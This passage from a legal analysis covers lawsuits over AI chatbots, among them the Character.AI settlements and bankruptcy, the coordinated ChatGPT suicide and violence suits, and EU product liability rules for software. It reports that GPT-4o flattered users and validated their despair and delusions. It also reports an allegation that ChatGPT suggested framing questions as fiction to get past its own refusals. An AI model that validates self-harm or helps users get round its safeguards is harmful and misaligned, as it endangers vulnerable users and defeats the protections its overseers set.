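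Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. Several groups tried to support them, including the digital rights organisations CDT and EFF in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) and the free speech group FIRE in *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE argued that early decisions about a new medium shape later law, so delay would itself discourage expression. Conway considered such briefs unhelpful and refused to accept them, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In July 2025 she also refused permission to appeal because the case would continue even if the companies won the appeal, and because the higher court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

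### The case for protecting chatbot output

People who argue that the First Amendment protects chatbot output start with the listener's rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reported Character Technologies' argument that people have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". If a state bans a story, someone who wants to read it loses much the same thing whether a novelist or a model wrote it.

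The Supreme Court's video game ruling, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), supports the defendants well. The Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. A role-play on Character.AI has all of these, and the user writes part of the dialogue. The Court struck down a law that restricted the sale of violent games to minors, so a young audience does not by itself remove the protection.

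Courts have also dismissed many suits that blamed films, music or games for a death. Some of those cases involved the suicide of a minor, as the company noted in its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*. One critic in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* also warned that, without speech protection, a government could control opinions, for example by requiring chatbots to recognise only two genders.

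The law professor John McGinnis objects to strict liability on other grounds. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that courts see the injury but cannot know enough about a system's wider benefits, so liability without fault could discourage useful AI. This concern is reasonable for strict liability, under which a careful company still has to pay, but it applies much less to Garcia's negligence claim, where the company could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care.

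### The case for liability

Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia's lawyers argued in court that a model's predictive text is not speech, and that even if it were, messages this harmful would not be protected. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the words Sewell received, whereas a novelist means something by a sentence and a publisher can read it before deciding to print it. Garcia also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might assume a person's intentions and accountability lay behind a model's text.

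The lack of a human speaker should not be enough on its own to deny a chatbot's output protection as speech. If it were, a state could ban a chatbot's summary of a senator's voting record just because no human wrote it.

The argument from design is stronger because it can succeed even if the output is speech. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots' constant availability and to memory that builds a psychiatric profile of a child. A court could find a company liable for having no age check, or for letting a child use the app all night, without deciding which ideas a Character may express. Human-like personas are a harder case. They may have done the most to draw Sewell in, but they are also the main reason people use the app, and they closely resemble the characters and dialogue that the Court protected in *Brown*.

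### How Google stayed in the case

Google argued that it could not be liable because it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but Conway let Garcia pursue two theories of liability against it.

On the first theory, Google supplied a component. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial role in integrating the part into a product and the integration made the product defective. Conway noted that Google would not be liable on this theory if Character Technologies had merely used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the product could not have existed without Google's specialised chips.

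Garcia alleged that this component, the language model, was defective because it was human-like. Conway accepted that allegation for the purposes of the motion, but it is hard to reconcile with her distinction between design and expression, because a model is human-like mainly in the text it produces.

The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires a wrong by somebody else, actual knowledge of that wrong and substantial assistance. Garcia tried to show knowledge with internal Google reports and research about LaMDA's dangers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticised this evidence as thin, pointing out that it went back to a decision Google made in 2021 and that the court could not yet consider any corrective measures Google had taken afterwards. He has a good point, since knowing that people read too much into chatbots is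 different from knowing that a particular company is selling a defective one.

On the question of assistance, Conway distinguished the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist group merely by giving it the same service as everyone else. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its cloud services to the start-up's needs. The ruling therefore poses little legal risk to a company that rents out standard computing power, but more to one that adapts its model or infrastructure for a companion app after its own staff have warned about the dangers.

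The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Conway kept them in the case provisionally, giving Garcia time to gather evidence that the company was merely their "alter ego" and allowing them to renew their objection after 90 days.

### The settlements and the changes for minors

A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The filings described a "mediated settlement in principle" that still needed court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The filings did not disclose the terms.

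Character Technologies had already changed its app. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with Characters by late November and introduce new age checks. Conway's order had not required this, because refusing to dismiss a case only allows it to continue. The company also faced the other families' suits and an FTC inquiry at the time, so it is hard to say how much her ruling contributed to the changes.

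Kentucky's attorney general has sued over conversations from 2025 in which Character.ai chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm and starvation. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safety measures. One reporter's tests are weak evidence of how often it still occurs.

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether any defect caused Sewell's death, and no court decided what Google knew. The case also left open how to apply the design defect tests to a language model. A safer design is easy to describe when the problem is a missing age check, but much harder to describe when developers cannot trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, a difficulty that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) noted.

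Other companies learned less from these settlements than from the FTC's consent orders. Anyone can read what the FTC's order requires DoNotPay to do for the next 20 years, but if Character Technologies or Google promised the families any changes, outsiders cannot tell what they promised or whether they are doing it.

### What later courts have made of the order

No appeals court reviewed the order before the case settled. Lawyers often discuss it, but it is unclear whether any later court has relied on it. Ulmer and colleagues read it together with a 2023 ruling on social media addiction, in which plaintiffs challenged features such as endless scrolling and weak parental controls rather than users' posts. They concluded that courts are extending the same approach to chatbots. That seems to describe the direction fairly, though two rulings on early motions are limited evidence of where the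 law will end up.

In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on children's social media feeds and said that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The judge's reasoning resembles the distinction that Conway took from Barrett, but a chatbot writes its own text rather than selecting posts as a feed does.

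Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that in July 2026 another court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over false statements by its AI. Defamation law has always imposed liability for some speech, so a claimant like Dr. Brandt would not have to show that a chatbot is a product.

The same disputes have returned in the suits against OpenAI, which has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service".

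### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. It mainly blamed high costs but also cited "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In December it chose a bid worth just over $32 million for its app, brand and models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

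The sale still needs the bankruptcy court's approval. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gave December 7 and 8 as the hearing dates. The sale includes 21 million user accounts, and state attorneys general have asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors first. Private suits and state investigations remain open, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

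In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, the buyer may owe nothing to families whose children were harmed before the sale, and those families would have to split the remaining money with other creditors. The ruling on suppliers could then matter more to the families than the ruling on products, because Google can still pay.

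## The ChatGPT injury and death suits

Garcia's suit has ended, but most of the many similar suits against OpenAI are still open. By December 1, 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 of them, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

California lets a single judge take over suits from different counties if they share important questions of fact or law. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Coordination saves both sides from questioning the same witnesses twelve times, but it does not decide who is right, and each case can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents, who had sued first, opposed it, perhaps because the order paused their case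 along with the newer ones.

The plaintiffs originally asked the court to coordinate eight suits, all about GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. Five concern people who died, the youngest aged 16 and the oldest 48. The plaintiffs in the other three survived, and say that ChatGPT caused or reinforced their delusions. All eight suits combine claims of strict liability, negligence and failure to warn with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

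Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that, at a hearing in July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits in the group to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Four more followed on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. As of early December 2026, he does not seem to have set a trial date or ruled on whether OpenAI can be liable.

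### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist", encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information it should have withheld. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

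The Raines and the other families make four main complaints about GPT-4o:

- It agreed with users too readily, even when they were expressing despair or delusions. AI researchers call this sycophancy.
- It remembered personal details from earlier conversations, which made it seem like a friend who knew the user well.
- It intervened weakly in long conversations. It might recommend a helpline and then carry on with the same subject. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.
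- OpenAI cut its safety testing short. The families allege that it squeezed months of tests into a week to launch before a Google product. They also say it ignored internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", as Fortune (2025) reported.

The complaint about testing matters mostly for negligence, because strict liability does not depend on how careful the maker was.

Four of the original suits, though not the Raines', also rely on the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because no one at the company chose the words ChatGPT wrote.

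### The two design tests and long conversations

The complaint about long conversations is a good test case for the two design defect tests because the Raines have proposed a specific alternative. They say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the conversations continued anyway. In their view, ChatGPT should have stopped the dangerous conversations, directed him to help and passed his messages to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported their allegation that OpenAI already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

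The first test is whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that ChatGPT did not. A parent would probably expect a homework tool that had detected danger hundreds of times to do more than continue the conversation. OpenAI can answer that California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and that few people have a settled idea of how a language model should respond to despair. The Raines' argument is strongest if they keep it to what a parent would expect, because the more they need experts to explain the flagging software, the more likely the judge is to use the other test.

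California's risk-benefit test gives injured people an unusual advantage. Once they show that a product's design contributed to their injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. OpenAI would therefore have to show what other users would lose under the Raines' alternative design.

Mistaken interruptions could be common. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 99 percent of those people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, then among a million users it would correctly flag 1,485 and wrongly flag 9,985. About 87 percent of the interrupted conversations would belong to people who were not in danger. The plaintiffs put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. With that many users, the detector would interrupt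 about 7 million people a week by mistake. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need almost 17,000 full-time reviewers.

The people interrupted by mistake would include nurses, novelists and the recently bereaved. Some people in real distress might also be worse off if the chatbot stopped answering than if it kept responding and urged them to call somebody. This also weakens the comparison with copyright, since a user who can't get a song lyric loses very little. Software can also check a lyric against the original, but it has no similar reference for judging whether a person is in despair.

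The Raines would have a stronger case if they proposed a narrower design that steps in only after repeated, high-confidence flags. Most people flagged by mistake would never collect 23 such flags, although a novelist writing about suicide might. OpenAI built something similar for teenagers in September 2025, when it introduced parental controls under which human reviewers can alert parents to signs of acute distress. The company would have difficulty arguing that this was impossible a few months earlier. The Raines' proposal is harder to defend for adults, who usually have no parent to alert and have a stronger claim to privacy.

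### The April 2025 sycophancy update

OpenAI could also point out that it is hard to trace a particular answer to particular programming, a problem that Garcia's case left unresolved. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the same problem. But OpenAI's own experience shows that a developer can change a model's general tendencies without being able to trace individual answers.

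On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. A week later, the company wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It concluded that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training had weakened the score that kept flattery in check.

The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. After users complained, OpenAI first changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

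OpenAI identified a design choice that made its model more sycophantic and reversed it within days, and users lost little of value when the older version returned. This is valuable evidence for the families. California also lets juries in strict liability cases hear about repairs a company made after an injury, though not as proof of negligence.

But the update probably caused few of the injuries in these suits. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and many of the other harms came after OpenAI withdrew it. Raine's parents therefore have to show that the older version was already too agreeable, which OpenAI did not concede in its account. For later injuries, the account is better evidence of what the company knew, because in it OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns.

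Some of the newer suits concern events long after the update. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib said ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer. Habib's lawyers can't rely on what OpenAI admitted about GPT-4o a year earlier, so they will need evidence about the model Mathias used.

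### Misuse and the terms of service

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed Adam's death partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing the service's safeguards or using it for self-harm.

Misuse usually defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI could easily foresee that unhappy teenagers would confide in ChatGPT. It accepted users from the age of 13 and, as the Garante had found in Italy, it took their word that a parent had agreed.

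Adam allegedly got past some of ChatGPT's refusals by saying that his questions were for a story, and his parents allege that ChatGPT suggested this. If the chat logs confirm that suggestion, a jury is unlikely to blame him. If they show that he found the method himself and persisted despite many refusals, the jury could reduce the damages to reflect his share of the fault.

The terms themselves give OpenAI little protection against strict liability. In California, minors can cancel most contracts, and a manufacturer generally can't use standard terms to avoid strict liability for a personal injury, even when the injured person is an adult.

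### Proving what caused a suicide

Causation may be OpenAI's strongest defence. The company says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which nobody else is legally responsible. A California appeals court set out the main exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), holding that a careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse to kill himself. The families' allegations that ChatGPT caused delusional disorders fit this exception well. The exception will be harder to apply to someone who planned his death carefully and seemed to understand what he was doing.

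OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him, and the Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. If pastors who knew him personally had no such duty, a chatbot company might not have one either. The Raines can reply that they accuse OpenAI of making the danger worse, not just of failing to prevent a suicide.

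The plaintiffs do not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. In California a defendant's conduct generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier illness does not rule out liability. But the jury still has to consider whether Adam would have died if ChatGPT had behaved differently. Experts could run the old model on his messages with a stronger safeguard to see what it would have written, but they could not find out how he would have responded.

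The number of suits is weak evidence of causation. The plaintiffs estimate that 67.7 million people in the United States used ChatGPT each week in 2025. At the US average of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, around 9,500 of them would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. A chatbot could also prevent some deaths and contribute to others.

The families therefore depend on the individual chat logs, which are unusually good evidence. The jury can read both sides of the conversation, including the messages in which ChatGPT recommended help, whereas in most suicide cases nobody has a complete record of what a friend or therapist said.

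### Section 230 and the verdict against Meta and YouTube

Section 230 protects online services from liability only for information that someone else supplied. If a user posts a dangerous challenge on a social network, the injured person can usually sue the user but not the network. The statute does not protect anyone who is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

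OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense in the Raine case. The best argument for this defense is that ChatGPT learned from text other people wrote and responds to what users type. But the model composes a new answer from these materials. No outside author wrote the false recommendation attributed to Dr. Brandt in Anna's case, so if Section 230 covered it, Dr. Brandt would have nobody to sue. OpenAI's argument is stronger when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page word for word, because somebody else provided that text.

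Section 230 is a bigger obstacle to suits against social media companies, because users write the posts. Plaintiffs have responded by suing over the design of the apps. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the companies' Section 230 arguments in November 2025 and sent three such cases to trial. These were bellwether trials, test cases from a larger group that help both sides judge what the rest are worth.

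The closest thing to a jury verdict on a chatbot came in March 2026, when the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media and the harm she suffered. Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately and negligently designed features that addicted young users, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

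The verdict is encouraging for the ChatGPT plaintiffs because the jury accepted that an app's design can cause psychological harm, but it does not bind Schulman or his juries. K.G.M. survived, so her lawyers did not have to overcome the old rule about suicide. The features she complained about are also easier to separate from words than ChatGPT's sycophancy is, which matters if OpenAI raises a free speech defense.

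### Victims who never used ChatGPT

Some of the people whose deaths led to these suits had never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to the suits, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). That suit is one of the twelve in JCCP 5431. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court.

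OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the second suit, or pause it until the state court had finished. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, ruling that the two cases could proceed at the same time. He did not consider whether OpenAI was liable. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and the risk of self-harm may differ from the risk of harm to others. This could matter later, because evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users would not automatically help Adams's estate.

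OpenAI can't blame victims like Adams for misusing ChatGPT, and these victims never accepted its terms. But their families have to explain why OpenAI should be liable for someone else's crime. The suits differ a lot in how much warning OpenAI allegedly had.

| Person or people harmed | Warning that OpenAI allegedly had | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Suzanne Adams | Her son's conversations, which did not trigger any safeguards | Part of JCCP 5431 |
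| Victims of the Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | The accused student's questions to ChatGPT | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first suit |
| Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, February 2026 | Staff had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits on December 7, 2026 |
| A woman whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her | She had reported him to OpenAI herself | In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked |

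#### The Florida State University shooting

Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people who died in the Florida State shooting. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). The accused student has pleaded not guilty.

Joshi alleges that the shooter asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to prevent "a specific plan for imminent harm to the public", according to PBS. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defense, which Joshi disputes. The court does not seem to have ruled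 yet.

Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argued that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously come from somebody planning a murder. This is persuasive for the question about the student union, which students routinely ask when they want a table at lunch. Joshi needs to show that the shooter's conversations as a whole revealed a plan, or that ChatGPT gave him help he could not easily have found elsewhere.

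She has some support in the general Florida rule on foreseeable risks that Conway applied in Garcia's case. But another federal judge can disagree with Conway, and may see a bigger difference between a company's duty to its own users and a duty to everyone those users might attack.

#### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Its systems had flagged the account for what the suits call "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it. The shooter later opened a second account. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 people who were present at the shooting sued in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The government of British Columbia has also sued.

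OpenAI mainly argues that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI says that it has no such relationship with its users and that it would have been difficult to know whom to warn.

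The plaintiffs could reply that they don't need the therapist rule if ChatGPT itself increased the danger, because a company ordinarily has to take care not to injure others through its own conduct. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT increased the danger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they also help the plaintiffs, since 1,800 refusals would have given OpenAI plenty of reason to look more closely at the user.

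The stalking case is closer to *Tarasoff*. The woman says that OpenAI's systems had deactivated the man's account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that she later reported him to the company. OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. She sued a day later. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge also ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within days. She was able to obtain protection before any decision on OpenAI's liability because she knew who was threatening her.

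#### What a duty to outsiders would require

These cases matter for other kinds of misuse because a user can also use a model to help commit fraud, a cyberattack or an attack with a weapon against someone who has no relationship with the developer. If courts reject any duty to outsiders, these victims could not sue over a defective chatbot, although injured users still could.

A duty to report users would also have drawbacks. Attackers are much rarer than people with suicidal thoughts. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would flag about 10,000 of them for each real attacker. OpenAI could not responsibly send all those names to the police, so people would have to review the conversations first. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers had already read the conversations, so that case supports a duty to report much better than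 the Florida one does.

Courts would also have to decide how much knowledge triggers the duty. If only actual knowledge counts, a company can reduce its liability by reading fewer conversations. A rule that covers what the company should have known would remove much of that incentive, but it would push companies to monitor users more closely. Neither rule would do much about models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't review those conversations or ban the user.

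## The European Union's new product liability rules for software

The families suing OpenAI in California may still have to persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product, a question that Judge Conway answered only in part in Garcia's case. European Union lawmakers have answered it by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and defines software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the company's servers. A developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer.

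A directive requires each member state to write certain rules into its own law. With a few exceptions, countries may not make this directive's rules stricter or more lenient. The binding articles come after numbered recitals, which explain what the lawmakers intended. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article. This matters for chatbots because the main limit on claims about bad advice is in a recital.

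### Which chatbots the new rules cover

The directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text applied the new rules to products launched after 9 December and the old rules to products launched before it, so neither covered products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

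The chatbots people use today are older than that. They stay under the 1985 rules unless the company makes a "substantial modification", which turns the chatbot into a new product on the day of the change. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the company's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
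- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot every few months could argue that it foresaw these replacements from the start. A court might instead treat each new model as a new product, which seems closer to how companies advertise them. In Anna's case, we assume the company launched its chatbot in Germany in January 2027, so the new rules clearly apply.

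### When one company supplies the model and another the app

Suppose the company behind Anna's chatbot app licensed its model from another developer. The model is then a component of the app, and both companies can be liable as manufacturers. The app company is liable for a defective component it built into the app. The model's developer is liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. If both are liable, Anna can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to split the payment.

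The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions, such as an instruction never to express doubt about doses. A company becomes a manufacturer itself if it substantially modifies another developer's model outside that developer's control, for instance by training it further, and then offers the result to customers. None of these companies can use its terms of service to limit what it owes Anna.

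The directive exempts free and open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, if the supplier develops or provides it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes such a model for research is therefore not liable for the model's defects. If a company builds the model into a paid app, the company is liable for them instead.

The exemption is less certain for a large company that offers its model as a free download. Supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial, and so can supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Some downloadable models also have licences that restrict how people can use them, so they may not qualify as open source.

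### Updates and learning after the sale

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive keeps this defence, except where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a company controls every chatbot that runs on its own servers.

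Under the new rules, if an update like OpenAI's April 2025 sycophancy update injured someone, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the chatbot had been safe at launch. It also could not blame the training process for a tendency that nobody intended. A recital states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

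The injured person would still have to show a defect. A court cannot find the earlier version defective solely because the company later released a better one, which protects companies that fix problems quickly. The court can still consider a recall or other safety measure along with the rest of the evidence.

### The kinds of harm that count

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. An AI agent's manufacturer could therefore be liable under these rules if the agent deleted a family's only copies of its photographs, but not if it deleted a company's accounts.

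Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to a recital, this means damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general state of health and that could require therapy. The delusional disorders in the California suits would probably qualify, but ordinary distress after an upsetting conversation would not.

The directive lets anyone injured by a defective product bring a claim, even if they were not its user. A court may not reduce the manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. In a case like Suzanne Adams's, the estate would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect was a cause of her killing.

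Dr. Brandt can't recover anything under the directive because it doesn't cover damage to reputation, invasion of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss. She still has to rely on the GDPR or national law. Anna can recover her medical costs and lost earnings, plus compensation for pain to the extent that German law allows it. Member states may not cap the amount, but she won't receive all of it if the company can't afford to pay.

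### Anna's claim, step by step

Anna has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive helps her prove the defect and the causal link.

1. **She makes her claim plausible.** Anna gives the court her saved conversation, her prescription and her hospital records. She doesn't yet have to prove a defect.
2. **The court orders disclosure.** On her request, the company must hand over relevant evidence, such as its tests of drug doses and complaints from other users. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company offers thousands of raw test logs, the court can require a version that she can understand, even if the company has to compile it specially.
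3. **The court may presume a defect.** It must do so if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
4. **The court may presume causation.** If Anna has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, she doesn't have to prove the link. Poisoning is a typical result of taking a weekly drug every day.
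5. **The court considers whether proof is excessively difficult.** If Anna still can't prove the defect or the link because the technology is too complex, she only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it.
6. **The company can rebut any of these presumptions.** It might show, for example, that Anna had already been taking the tablets daily before she asked.

The fifth step is the most important for language models. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and hardly anyone outside the company could explain to that standard why a model produced a particular sentence. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. Under them, a claimant must argue that her case is difficult to prove, but she doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain the AI system's characteristics and how they contribute to it.

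Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three defence lawyers, reported that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws. Dropping it would make the presumption easier to obtain and may conflict with the ban on stricter national rules. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

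Disclosure also has a gap, because the company has to hand over only evidence that it has. If it never tested the chatbot's answers about doses, it has no results to withhold, and the presumption for failing to disclose does not apply. Anna could ask the chatbot the same question a few hundred times herself, but this would prove little if the company had since updated the model.

### Whether bad information is a defect

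Anna's claim is most likely to fail on a question of law. The recital that brings AI systems into the directive also states that "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and that the rules should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. The company will argue that a sentence about methotrexate is only information.

A defendant can cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the 1985 rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not one of the printed paper's own properties.

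Anna has good answers to this. A newspaper carries words that somebody wrote beforehand, but a chatbot's software produces its answer when it runs, and under the same recital software can cause damage "through its execution". Under another recital, live traffic data counts as a component of a navigation system. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, the directive can't exclude every injury caused through information.

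The company could object that it is odd to hold it strictly liable for a sentence giving the wrong dose when the publisher of an e-book containing the same sentence would not be. But a publisher can check the book before selling it, whereas Anna's safety depends on how the company designed the software, and product liability covers design.

As in the United States, she would therefore do better to describe the defect as the missing check on doses than as the false sentence. The chatbot is a product under the directive, but a court still has to separate its design from its words. The presumptions don't help much here, because they fill gaps in the evidence and don't define what legally counts as a defect.

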